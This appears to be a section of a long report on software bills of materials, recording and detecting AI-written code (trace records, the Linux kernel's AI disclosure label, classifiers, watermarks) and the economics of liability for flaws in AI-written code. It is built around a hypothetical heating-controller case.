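Suppose the volunteer named the library HearthKey, and the heating company built version 1.4.2 into its controllers. The company's SBOM would contain an entry like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name | HearthKey | Tells people which library it is |
| Version | 1.4.2 | Separates faulty releases from repaired ones |
| Producer | HearthKey project | Gives a contact for security problems |
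| Identifier | pkg:conan/hearthkey@1.4.2 | Lets programs look the library up in databases |
| Dependency | Controller firmware 1.0 includes HearthKey | Links the library to the product |
| File hash | SHA-256: 9f2c…e41b | Confirms which file the company used |

The identifier is a package URL, which contains the library's name, its version and the system that distributes it (here Conan, which serves C and C++ programs). The hash is a string that a program calculates from the file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, so an investigator in 2029 could tell whether the company had altered the library.

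These fields follow *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It defines the producer as the entity that created the component, which here is the volunteer's project. No field records how the volunteer wrote the code.

### How a new CVE leads to the affected products

The heating company learns of the flaw from the attack, so its own SBOM comes too late to help. The list is more useful to other companies that use HearthKey, such as a maker of electric window blinds:

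1. On 14 March 2029 the volunteer releases a repaired version, 1.4.3, and a CVE for the flaw appears. It names HearthKey and gives the affected versions as 1.4.0 to 1.4.2.
2. Vulnerability databases add the library's identifier in a form that scanners can read.
3. That night, the blind maker's scanner compares the new record with all the SBOMs the company has stored. One of them lists HearthKey 1.4.1, which is in the affected range.
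4. The dependency field shows that this copy is in the firmware of one model of blinds. According to the sales records, the company has sold 12,000 of them.
5. An engineer checks whether the blinds use the faulty login check. If they do, the company sends out an update.

Many organisations had no software bill of materials (SBOM) when the Log4j flaw became public. But a company can only match an SBOM against published flaws, so even a perfect one would not have warned the heating company in January 2028. For latent flaws, an SBOM shortens only the time between discovery and repair.

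The database and the SBOM also have to use the same name for a component. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which tools wrote the name of one small Java library in three different ways. The vulnerability expert Art Manion considers inconsistent naming the basic obstacle, according to CyberScoop's *The slow rise of SBOMs meets the rapid advance of AI*. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's early work on SBOMs, thinks software that accepts approximate matches can solve it.

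A match does not prove that a product is in danger, because the product may never run the faulty part of the library. A supplier can state this in a document called a VEX statement, which scanners use to remove false alarms. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on four small programs. All four contained a vulnerable version of Log4j, but only three of the programs could reach the vulnerable code. When given a VEX statement that one library in these programs was unaffected, two scanners kept warning about all four programs, and the third cleared all four, including the three that were vulnerable.

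### What the rules require

In May 2021 President Biden ordered measures to secure the software that federal agencies buy. Two months later, a US government agency published the first minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM). FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements* lists their seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship, author of the SBOM, and time. CISA published a draft revision in August 2025 and the final version on 29 July 2026, together with 17 other agencies, most of them outside the United States. The list now has 17 fields, including the file hash, the licence and a digital signature.

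The revision also asks for a deeper list. The 2021 version asked only for top-level components, those the product uses directly. The new one adds the components inside those, with no limit on depth. The guidance is not binding, but if a list follows it, the reader should be able to conclude that a new flaw in an unlisted library does not affect the product.

Companies mostly write SBOMs in one of two international standard formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP, a software security non-profit. CISA dropped a third format, SWID tags, from its guidance in 2026 because few people used it for SBOMs.

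The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The SBOM must cover "at least the top-level dependencies" and be in a common machine-readable format, though the Act does not specify which one. Makers must give the SBOM to the authorities on reasoned request, but do not have to publish it or show it to customers.

HearthKey is a top-level component of the heating controller, so the Act requires the company to list it. If the company had instead used a larger smart-home toolkit that contained HearthKey, it could have satisfied the Act by listing only the toolkit, and the CVE of March 2029 would have matched nothing in its SBOM. CISA's guidance recommends listing both, but unlike the European Act, it is voluntary.

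US federal policy has moved away from a single rule. Friedman told CyberScoop that Biden's order was meant to require SBOMs from federal suppliers, but that the requirement ended up as part of a form in which suppliers attest that they follow secure development practices. In memos in 2022 and 2023, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to collect these attestations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Biden issued another cybersecurity order in January 2025, and the Trump administration later withdrew a plan to write attestation collection into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

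On 23 January 2026 OMB cancelled both memos, calling the old system "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" (quoted in Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Each agency can now set requirements that suit its own risks (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). An agency may still ask a supplier for an SBOM, and Congress has separately required one from companies seeking approval for medical devices. A company that sells heating controllers only to American households has no comparable federal duty.

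### When AI-written code has no entry

HearthKey has an SBOM entry because the volunteer published it as a library. If the heating company's engineers had instead asked the agent for a login check and put the result directly into the firmware, the SBOM would list the firmware, with the heating company as its producer, but not the login check. If fifty companies did the same and received the same faulty check, their SBOMs would have no shared entry for it that a scanner could match.

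Matching also fails when an agent rewrites part of a library instead of importing it. The product may then contain a known flaw but not the component listed in the CVE. Rasheed and colleagues expect AI tools to make this more common, because these tools tend to write code directly into a project to avoid outside components.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a test showing that flaws can survive a rewrite. The researchers had agents rewrite 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. They told the agents about past flaws of other kinds and instructed them not to repeat those flaws. Another agent searched the new libraries once and found several repeated flaws per library on average. The researchers do not give exact numbers, and they found many false alarms in agents' reports on other software, so the true rate is uncertain. Still, a company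 that switched to one of these libraries might see the old CVEs disappear from its scanner's results while some of the flaws remained in its product.

CISA advises developers who paste in part of another project to list it as if it were a separate, renamed copy of that project. This helps if the developer knows where the code came from. But a coding agent usually does not name a source, and there may not be a single source.

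Scanners may miss a vulnerability in a renamed copy of a library even when the SBOM lists the copy correctly. In a test of one library, Rasheed and colleagues renamed a vulnerable version of Log4j and gave four scanners SBOMs that listed the copy. When the SBOM did not mention the original, no scanner found the flaw. Three of the four found it when an SPDX SBOM linked the copy to the original through `hasVariant`, but none did when a CycloneDX SBOM gave the same information in `pedigree.variants`.

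Experts disagree about how far this will undermine SBOMs. Sounil Yu of the security company Knostic told CyberScoop he had instructed a coding assistant to build software without outside components, and he expects a nearly endless variety of such code. Brian Fox of Sonatype, which sells tools for managing components, called the idea of a future without shared components "kind of insane". Friedman doubts that models trained on code full of outside components will stop using them.

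Agents still import components. In tests reported in *YUL* (2026), coding agents chose an outdated version of a component in 29% of runs with Anthropic's Opus and 39% with DeepSeek. An SBOM is well suited to this problem because it lists each component's name and version. However, a scanner can check only imported libraries, and the same project can also contain rewritten ones.

### Bills of materials for AI are about the product's own models

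An "AI bill of materials" usually lists the AI models and datasets inside a product, so it may not help trace code that an AI wrote. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that ordinary SBOMs do not describe these models and datasets well. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners issued separate guidance on what an AI bill of materials should contain. The guidance is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

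If the heating controller used a model to learn when a family comes home, an AI bill of materials would list that model. Without such a model, the list would be empty, even though an AI wrote the controller's login check.

Several fields in the current formats look as if they might name the model that wrote the code, but they have other purposes:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| SBOM Tool Name, in CISA's guidance | The program that generated the SBOM |
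| `createdBy`, in SPDX | The person, organisation or program that created the SBOM |
| Citations, in CycloneDX 1.7 | Where the information in the SBOM came from |
| `ai_AIPackage`, in SPDX 3.0 | An AI model as a package, with its name and version |
| `cdx:ai-ml:model`, in CycloneDX | Properties of an AI model |
| `pedigree`, in CycloneDX | How a component came about or changed |

The `createdBy` field is the easiest to misread. SPDX (2025) noted in comments on CISA's draft that it can name a software agent, but only as the author of the bill of materials. The best place to record a coding model would be the `pedigree` field. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*, the official text of CycloneDX, defines this field as data on a component's lineage or on the process that created or altered it. A company could name its coding agent there, but scanners would not look for it unless everyone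 recorded it in the same way.

As of early December 2026, neither format appears to have adopted a dedicated field for the model that wrote a component. The closest proposal is CycloneDX 2.0, which CycloneDX announced for autumn 2026, with approval by the standards body Ecma expected in December. It would record an agent's "declared behavior", such as which tools the agent may use and when a person must approve its work, and the "observed behavior" of the finished system. A coding agent could write the record of observed behavior itself when it delivers the software. No field for the model's name appears in the announcement. For version 3.1 of its format, SPDX (2026) plans to collect more information on provenance and to map its fields to the Cyber Resilience Act.

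TODO Group (2026), a network of people who manage open-source work at companies, described a demonstration that comes closer to what a product maker would need. It records how software was produced, including which people approved the agent's changes, and the record moves with the code. Confusingly, this is also called an "AI-BOM". It combines existing signing tools and doesn't add a new field to SPDX or CycloneDX.

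### How accurate the lists are

CISA removed its advice on tolerating mistakes in SBOMs, saying that tools have improved enough since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data. A month earlier, Reichmann and colleagues had concluded that the available tools could not produce SBOMs reliable enough for security work.

Researchers tested five popular free SBOM generators on small programs in six languages, in 225 runs. The tools found most components installed by a package manager such as Conan. None found a library whose source file the researchers had copied into the project. When the researchers built a library into the finished program without a package manager, two tools found it in Java, and none did in C or Rust.

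The result for C matters for household devices because their firmware is often written in C. If the heating company's engineers had compiled HearthKey into the firmware by hand, probably none of the five tools would have listed it, even though the Cyber Resilience Act requires the SBOM to include it as a top-level component. The company's SBOM would have looked complete, and its scanner would have found nothing on 14 March 2029. The researchers used the tools' normal settings, and one tool can search more deeply if the user chooses. CISA's optimism seems justified for libraries that package managers install, but not for much of the software in devices.

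Some of the disagreement is about what to count as a component. Reichmann and colleagues found that official definitions conflict. For example, code that a program loads while running counts under the German cybersecurity agency's definition but, on their reading, not under the Cyber Resilience Act. Two honest companies could therefore produce different lists for the same product.

AI may improve software bills of materials. *From Component Snapshots to Lifecycle Traces* (2026) tested an AI agent that follows components from the source code to the running program. On 105 real projects, the agent scored 96.69% at judging whether known vulnerabilities affected them, compared with about 78% for the best traditional tool, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* used agents to work backwards from a finished device by reading its firmware,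 identifying the open-source projects in it and looking for their known flaws, though people still had to check the results. A company that lost track of its components years ago may be able to reconstruct part of the list this way.

### Whether SBOMs are worth the trouble

SBOMs can help settle who pays as well as speed up repairs. Suppose HearthKey had come from the software firm with twelve employees, and the heating company wanted the firm to contribute to the €9,000 the company had paid the family. The firm might reply that the company had used an old version or changed the code. The company could answer both objections with a signed SBOM from January 2028 that included the version and file hash. Because the maker must keep its documentation for at least ten years, this evidence should still exist when a flaw surfaces late. In the original case, though, the SBOM identifies only a volunteer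 who owes nothing, and it doesn't help with a claim against the AI provider.

The list can also count against the company that keeps it. If the CVE had appeared in June 2028 and the company had ignored it until the attack, the family's lawyer could use the SBOM to show that the company could have found the problem. Steve Springett, who chairs the group behind CycloneDX, told CyberScoop that many legal departments do not want to disclose more than they have to. Their worry is understandable, but it is a poor reason for lawmakers to drop the requirement, since a company that acts on warnings has much less to fear.

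Most of the work is in dealing with the warnings. Free tools can generate a new list for every release, but someone has to decide which matches matter. If a scanner produces 40 warnings a month and each takes half an hour to check, an engineer spends 20 hours a month checking them. That is a small burden for a large manufacturer but a heavy one for a company with three employees.

Few customers have used SBOMs so far. Fox said surveys show that only about 30% of people do anything about them, largely because they are optional. The Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs mandatory for makers, but it gives buyers no right to see them. A family would have little use for one anyway. A hotel chain could use one, and buyers are free under the Act to demand more than it requires when they purchase a product. If the chain had asked for SBOMs for all its connected devices, it could have searched them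 for HearthKey on 14 March 2029 and disconnected the affected devices the same day.

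## Whether the AI origin of a line of code can be recorded or proved

A software bill of materials (SBOM) can lead an investigator from the heating controller to version 1.4.2 of HearthKey, but no further. To learn that a coding agent wrote the login check, the investigator needs either a record made at the time or a test that recognises AI-written code. A good record can name the model and lead to the original request. Tests provide much weaker evidence, and they often mistake human code for AI code.

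### Why version control hides the agent

Programmers keep source code in a version control system, usually Git. Each saved change, called a commit, records an author's name, a date and a message. The command `git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line of a file. For HearthKey's login check, it would show the volunteer's name and a date in November 2027.

The agent does not appear in the Git history because it worked on the volunteer's computer, under the volunteer's name. Git takes the author's name from a settings file and has no field for the tool that produced the code. An entry for 500 lines accepted from an agent therefore looks the same as one for 500 lines typed by hand, unless the person or the tool mentions the agent in the commit message.

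Later edits can also mislead an investigator. If the volunteer ran a formatting program over the file in 2028, `git blame` would date much of the login check to 2028, though a patient investigator could still step back through the older commits. A harder problem is that this flaw is an omission. Nobody can look up who wrote a missing line, so the investigator has to look up the lines around it.

### Agent Trace

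A trace record can fill the gap by listing which lines came from AI. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for such records, published in January 2026 by the company behind a widely used AI code editor. For the login check, a full record might contain the following:

| Field | Entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the record | 14 November 2027, 20:10 | Yes |
| File | `src/login.c` | Yes |
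| Lines | 40 to 95 | Yes |
| Contributor type | `ai` | No |
| Model | Provider and model version | No |
| Conversation | Web address of the session | No |
| Revision | ID of the Git commit | No |
| Content hash | Short code calculated from the lines | No |

To use the record, an investigator runs `git blame` on a line to identify the commit, finds the trace for that commit and file, and looks for the range that includes the line. The content hash still identifies the passage if someone moves it, but usually not if someone reformats it.

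The format has four contributor types: `human`, `ai`, `mixed` and `unknown`. The `mixed` type covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, which are very different cases in a dispute over money. If the agent had written a correct login check and the volunteer had deleted half of it, the code could be recorded as `mixed`. It could also be recorded that way if the volunteer had written the check and the agent had deleted half.

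A valid record can omit the model and even the fact that an AI was involved, because many fields are optional. Cursor also lets toolmakers decide where to store the records and what to do when developers combine or rewrite commits, so a record may point to a commit that no longer exists in the project's history.

Cursor says the format does not address legal ownership, the origin of training data or code quality. So a record could show that a model wrote lines 40 to 95, but not whether anyone had read them. The format also has no field for a signature. If the heating company produced an unsigned record in 2029, the AI provider could reasonably ask whether someone had written it after the attack.

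### The Linux kernel tries a label and drops it

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most servers and many household devices. In early 2026, its developers tried a simpler approach. Anyone who submitted AI-written code had to review it, take full responsibility for it and add their own "Signed-off-by" line to the commit message. AI agents were not allowed to sign. The submitter also had to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model version, such as `Claude:claude-3-opus`.

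By July, developers were arguing about the second line. Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising. Jeff Layton wanted to delete the requirement because he said not everyone followed it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) replied that another kernel document still told contributors to disclose their tools. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that he already found the label useful for many changes.

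Disclosure was hard to enforce from the start because, as one developer wrote in another message, people can deny using AI. The developer thought this had probably happened in the kernel's memory-management code, though nobody could prove it. Brauner thought the information mattered only during review and was "just noise" in the permanent history. In an exchange quoted by Maiolino (2026), he recalled that he had already persuaded systemd, another Linux project, to forbid crediting AI tools as authors. According to the same exchange, Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids "assisted-by" lines.

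Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, asked on 22 July whether there was a consensus for the short form. He noted that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before accepting changes. The short form was in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* by early September. It was easier to defend as a neutral label, but it omitted the detail that matters most for liability. A company that wants to recover money from an AI provider has to know which one, and "LLM" does not identify the provider.

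Maintainers decided at a meeting in Prague on 8 October to drop even the short form, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that about 10% of 18,533 recent commits had carried the label. That figure does not show how many people had left it off, because nobody knows how many of the other commits involved AI. But the developers believed AI use was much more common than 10%, and Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the label too.

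By early November the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentioned the label, though a person must still review the code, sign it and take responsibility for it. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still says that contributors should disclose substantial AI help, and it suggests including the prompts if a few of them produced most of the code. Developers at the meeting preferred to put this information in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of changes, rather than in the commit message. The email is kept in a public archive but is not stored with the code.

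LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a critic's personal blog, complains that nobody will now be able to tell easily whether AI introduced a terrible defect. That is a little too strong, since an investigator can search the archive. It would be fair for a small project like HearthKey, which probably has no cover letters to search.

### What a signed build statement adds

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of security levels for how developers build software. At its higher levels, the service that turns source code into a finished program also issues a statement, called an attestation, that records the program's hash, the source it came from and the service that built it. The service signs the attestation, so a developer cannot easily forge it.

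For the heating controllers, an attestation from January 2028 would prove which version of the source went into the firmware. This is useful because the source and the finished package can differ. In the xz attack, part of the backdoor was in the release package but missing from the public version history.

An attestation of this kind does not show who wrote the source. If an agent's work is committed to Git under the volunteer's name, the build service signs a statement about the volunteer's commit. However, a company could sign a trace record with similar tools and have an independent service timestamp it. The provider could then no longer argue that the company had made up the record after the attack, but entries in the record could still have been false when the company signed it.

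### A search of 180 million repositories

Without a trace record, an investigator can look for marks that agents leave by habit. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for four kinds:

- a separate account under which the agent commits its work
- a standard phrase in the commit message, such as "Generated by Replit"
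- a suffix on the developer's name, such as "(aider)"
- a settings file for the agent in the project.

Searching for only one kind of trace misses most of the activity. In data up to autumn 2025, the researchers found 850,157 commits linked to Anthropic's Claude Code by searching for either its account or its standard phrases. Searching for the account alone found 28,154, or 3.3%. The search phrases also need constant checking. The first one for Replit matched four commits in the same data, and a corrected one matched 312,705.

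The researchers checked 495 results by hand, and every match they checked for an agent's own account was correct. The check measures how often a match is right, but not how many AI-written commits the search missed, so the totals are minimums. A match also does not prove that the agent wrote the whole change, because some commits with an agent's name in the message were mainly human work.

Some popular tools left almost no trace in commits. Cursor's settings file appeared in 28,909 projects in the December 2024 data, but the researchers found no commits they could attribute to it. GitHub Copilot's file appeared in 92,276 projects, while its marks appeared in fewer than 0.5% of commits. A settings file shows that someone prepared the project for an agent, but not whether anyone used the agent or which lines it wrote.

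The record that an AI agent wrote a piece of code can later disappear, as it has with OpenAI's Codex. Another research group had counted 814,522 pull requests (proposed changes) from Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. They explain that projects often accept pull requests through a "squash merge", which combines a pull request's commits into one and drops the agent's name. The pull request may still name Codex, but someone with only a copy of the code and its history won't see it.

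So the result for HearthKey would depend largely on which tool the volunteer used. Claude Code has added its name to commit messages by default, so a volunteer who never changed that setting would have left a clear trace. One who used Cursor's editor might have left only a settings file.

### Classifiers and watermarks

If no mark survives, an investigator can try to judge the code by its style. Classifiers look for patterns more common in AI output, such as very predictable wording. Wang and colleagues found that seven detectors designed for ordinary text worked poorly on code, because each either missed too many AI-written files or flagged too many human ones. They then combined several detectors into a new one, which reached the accuracy of about 72% mentioned earlier.

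Their test may even have been easier than a real investigation. The researchers took the human examples from 2008 to 2010 to be sure that people had written them. The AI examples came from 11 recent models, and more than half were web and other application code, compared with about a quarter of the human examples. A detector could therefore do fairly well by distinguishing old code from new or one kind of program from another, which would not help with code from 2027.

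Suppose 300 of 1,000 libraries are AI-written. At the error rates that Wang and colleagues published, a detector would flag about 220 of them and about 200 of the 700 human-written ones, so only slightly more than half of its flags would be correct. No sensible court would make a provider pay on that evidence, and a flag also would not identify the provider.

A watermark could be better evidence of AI origin because the provider adds it deliberately. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next pieces of text into two halves at each step, and the model is made slightly more likely to pick from one of them. Anyone with the key can later count how often the text uses the favored half. If the code has 200 places where there was a real choice, and 130 of them use the favored half, the chance of unmarked code having at least that many is less than one in 50,000.

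A login check is too short to test reliably. If it contains 20 choices and 13 fall in the preferred half, the same proportion as before, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 13%. Code also leaves fewer choices than prose, because a misplaced bracket stops the program from working. An investigator would have to test the whole library, and would then learn only that a model had written much of it.

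Ordinary editing weakens both methods. A formatting program replaces the spacing and line breaks that a classifier may rely on. Renaming a variable replaces the model's choice everywhere the name appears, and in some designs it also spoils the count for the text that follows. Another AI model asked to tidy the code may replace nearly everything. Both methods are weaker still on firmware, because converting source code into firmware usually discards comments and many names.

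A watermark also needs the provider's cooperation, and Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot cover code that already exists. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Watermarks may eventually help with large amounts of code from the main providers, but they are a poor way to prove who wrote twenty lines of HearthKey.

### Following the login check back from March 2029

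After the attack, the heating company's engineers find that the controller accepts a token from the wrong device. They want to know where the mistake came from.

| Step | With version control only | With a full, signed record |
|---|---|---|
| From the controller to the library | Build files or the SBOM lead to HearthKey 1.4.2 | An attestation also confirms the exact source |
| From the library to the change | `git blame` leads to the volunteer's commit | The same |
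| From the change to an AI | The trail breaks unless the message mentions one | The record marks the lines as AI-written |
| From an AI to the provider | Unknown | The record names the model version |
| From the model to the prompt | Only the volunteer's memory | A link leads to the session, if the log still exists |

The trail therefore usually ends at the third step. The engineers can ask the volunteer, which may well be the quickest method. The volunteer doesn't face strict liability and might gladly explain that an agent wrote the check. But after sixteen months they may not remember which model they used, and a lawyer might advise them to say nothing in case someone sues them for negligence.

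The session log is the best evidence, because it would show whether the volunteer mentioned several devices, whether the agent warned about the missing check and how soon the volunteer accepted the code. It is also the most likely to be lost. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' new chats and coding sessions for five years if they let it train models on them, and for 30 days otherwise. If the volunteer used a tool with the same rules in November 2027 and allowed training, the provider would keep the log until November 2032. If the volunteer did not allow training, the provider would delete it in December 2027, before the heating company had sold any controllers.

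Even five years is short compared with the period in which a claim can be brought. The family can sue until January 2038 if the attack comes late enough. The volunteer's own computer might hold a copy of the session, but people replace their laptops and many tools delete old sessions automatically. A trace record would still identify the model after the log was deleted, but its link to the log would no longer work.

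A company whose own engineers use a coding agent is in a much better position, because it can save the logs itself. Ten thousand one-megabyte sessions take up ten gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Confidentiality and legal risk are harder problems than storage. The logs may contain customers' data or evidence that an engineer approved 2,000 lines in a minute, and an injured family could ask a court to order the company to disclose them.

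### Whether anyone should have to keep records

Supporters want records of AI origin for three purposes. If a provider discovers that one model version tends to omit the device check, it could warn every project whose records name that version, much as a carmaker recalls cars with a faulty brake. A company that has paid injured families could use a record to recover money from the provider. And researchers could learn which tools produce more faults. Someone made this last point in the July discussion, describing the kernel's label as a source of some incomplete data on bug rates with and without AI.

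Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. Nobody could make that comparison without labels, and it may still be misleading if the labels are incomplete.

Critics reply that a record is easy to omit, and the kernel's experience supports them. They also worry that disclosure puts honest contributors at a disadvantage. Under the kernel's guidelines, a maintainer may examine a disclosed AI contribution more strictly, give it lower priority than human work or reject it outright. This is reasonable because reviewers have limited time, but it gives contributors a reason to hide their use of AI, since disclosure could add two weeks to the wait and hiding it gets them an easier review.

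Copyright may give companies another reason to avoid detailed trace records. LPAR quotes US Copyright Office guidance that people can claim protection only for their own contributions to a partly AI-generated work. A detailed trace record would show competitors exactly which lines a company may be unable to protect.

Automatic records address part of this criticism. Claude Code left hundreds of thousands of labels in public projects because it adds them by default, while the kernel project relied on people to follow a rule that many had never heard of. Defaults do not stop someone who wants to hide an AI's involvement, but most omissions are probably due to ignorance or indifference.

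Gaps in the records matter less for warning projects about a fault than for bringing a claim against the provider. Suppose fifty projects contain the same faulty check and twenty have records. The provider can warn those twenty, and its public warning may reach some of the others. But the twenty records don't help a company bring a claim if its own product is among the other thirty. A missing record also doesn't prove that a company's code is human-written.

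Finally, critics argue that recording or proving the AI origin of code matters little if the product maker pays anyway. They are right in the case of the family with the burst pipes, because strict liability depends on the defect, not on who wrote the code. The exemption for volunteers and the EU's product safety rules don't depend on AI origin either.

Under negligence law, a court mostly asks how carefully someone chose, tested or reviewed the code. Whether an AI wrote the code may affect the answer, for example if careful companies give an agent's work an extra security test, but a log of the review would usually be more useful than proof of authorship. In a contract claim against the provider, however, the customer has to show that the faulty code came from that provider's service, and a customer that uses three coding tools may not know which one wrote a particular function.

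The view that the AI provider should share the cost depends on proof more than the other views do. Someone has to show that an AI wrote the check and identify the provider. If the claim is that the tool was defective, they also need the model version, so an expert can test the right model. The provider may once have had all this information in its logs, but a court can only order it to hand over evidence it still has. As long as a missing log mainly hurts the claimant, a provider that expects such claims has little financial reason to keep its logs longer than 30 days.

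## Who can prevent the harm at least cost, and who can bear the rest

Even with a perfect record of which model wrote a faulty login check, lawmakers would still have to decide whether making the model's provider pay does any good. Economists who study accident law look for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of the harm from accidents and the effort of preventing them.

### Calabresi, Hand and Shavell

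Guido Calabresi, an American law professor and later a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A court then doesn't have to know the right precaution, because the party that pays has an incentive to find it. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, considers the book the most important on tort theory in fifty years and credits it with the language of the debate, including the phrase "cheapest cost avoider". In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff looked for the party best placed both to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. With AI-written code, no single party fits this description, because the provider controls the model while the product maker knows the product.

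Calabresi also counted the further harm a loss does when one person has to bear all of it. A family may have to borrow to pay a €9,000 plumber's bill, while 10,000 customers could share the same bill for 90 cents each. The party that can prevent harm at least cost may therefore not be the best one to bear the losses that nobody can cheaply prevent.

Learned Hand's formula for negligence, B < P × L, comes from a case in which three companies had been careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (2d Cir. 1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have saved it, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody knew it was leaking. Hand used the formula, without putting numbers into it, to explain why the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. He limited the ruling to daylight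 working hours. The owner could recover all its losses from the collision, but only two-thirds of those from the sinking.

Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so B should be compared with the part of P × L that the precaution removes.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two liability rules in a mathematical model. The total expected loss is the amount of a risky activity someone carries on multiplied by the expected loss per unit of activity, which depends on how much care they take. Under strict liability, the person pays for the whole loss, so they have a reason to choose sensible levels of both care and activity. Under negligence, they pay nothing once they are careful enough, so the rule gives them no reason to limit the activity. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers drive carefully under either rule but still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence,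 fares don't include the cost of those accidents, so people take too many taxis.

For a coding tool, *y* is the amount of code people ask it to write. The same problem affects anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as a company's research into safer technology. A judge can decide whether a provider should have tested its model for a known mistake, but would struggle to decide how much the provider should spend on research.

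Shavell's results also suggest that contracts are enough only if buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones. Restaurants have a reason to be clean even without liability if diners know how clean each one is. That reason disappears if diners know only the average, because a clean restaurant then cannot charge more than a dirty one. Companies that buy coding tools are probably closer to diners who know only the average, since few of them can measure how often a tool leaves out a security check.

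### The same flaw in 10,000 products

Suppose one model has written the same flaw into 10,000 products. Each product has a 1% chance of causing a €100,000 loss, so the expected loss is €1,000 per product and €10 million in all. The provider can spend €2 million to correct the model and the code it has already written, which would remove 60% of the expected loss. Each product maker can spend €3,000 to review its own product, which would remove 90% of whatever risk remains in it.

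| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €10 million | €10 million |
| Provider only | €2 million | €4 million | €6 million |
| Makers only | €30 million | €1 million | €31 million |
| Both | €32 million | €0.4 million | €32.4 million |

The provider's correction is worth making because it costs €2 million and saves €6 million. A review would cost each maker €3,000 and save only €900. The provider is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, although its correction removes less of the risk than the reviews would.

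Whether the provider acts depends on the liability rule:

| Rule | Does the provider correct the model? | Who bears the expected loss left? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | No | Victims, €10 million |
| Negligence | Yes, if victims can sue it successfully | Victims, €4 million |
| Makers strictly liable, no recourse | No | Makers, €10 million |
| Makers strictly liable, full recourse against the provider | Yes | Provider, €4 million |
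| Provider strictly liable | Yes | Provider, €4 million |

No maker reviews its product under any of these rules. Under negligence, the result also depends on which savings the court counts. The court has to compare the €2 million with the expected savings across all 10,000 products. If it counted only the €600 that the correction would be expected to save in a single family's case, spending €2 million would look unreasonable.

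Without recourse, the makers could in theory pay for the correction themselves. Each would contribute €200 and save €600, but each would do better still by letting the others pay. Makers have limited legal means of recovering money from the provider, so current law often resembles the rule without recourse.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) points out that a liable provider might easily pass the cost on to its business customers through higher access fees. If the provider passed on the cost of recourse in the example, the makers would pay €600 per product for the correction and the remaining losses, which is still €400 less than they would pay without recourse.

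### When each product could cause a €2 million loss

If the possible loss is €2 million per product and everything else stays the same, the expected loss rises to €20,000 per product, or €200 million in all. A review is then worth paying for even after the provider has corrected the model, because it costs €3,000 and reduces the expected loss by €7,200. The total cost, including the remaining expected losses, is €82 million if only the provider acts, €50 million if only the makers do, and €40 million if both do.

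Full recourse is now the wrong rule. The makers can pass every loss on to the provider, so they skip the review, and the total is €82 million. Without recourse, they review their products but the provider does nothing, and the total is €50 million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes more generally that where several parties can each reduce the harm, one that faces no liability is likely to do too little.

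Dividing the losses equally would work in both versions of the example. If the possible loss were €100,000, the provider would save €3 million by spending €2 million to correct the model, and the makers would still have no reason to review. If it were €2 million, each maker would save €3,600 by spending €3,000 on a review, and the provider would still correct the model. Any share for the provider between about 34% and 58% would give the same result.

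Lam (2015) reached a similar conclusion in a model of software vendors and their customers, where a minimum security standard combined with partial liability worked better than full vendor liability. A court could also get both sides to act by letting a maker recover from the provider only if the maker had done the reviews that were worth their cost. A negligence rule could do the same, since a court applying Hand's formula would find either side careless for doing nothing, but the victims would bear the remaining €8 million.

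### What the example leaves out

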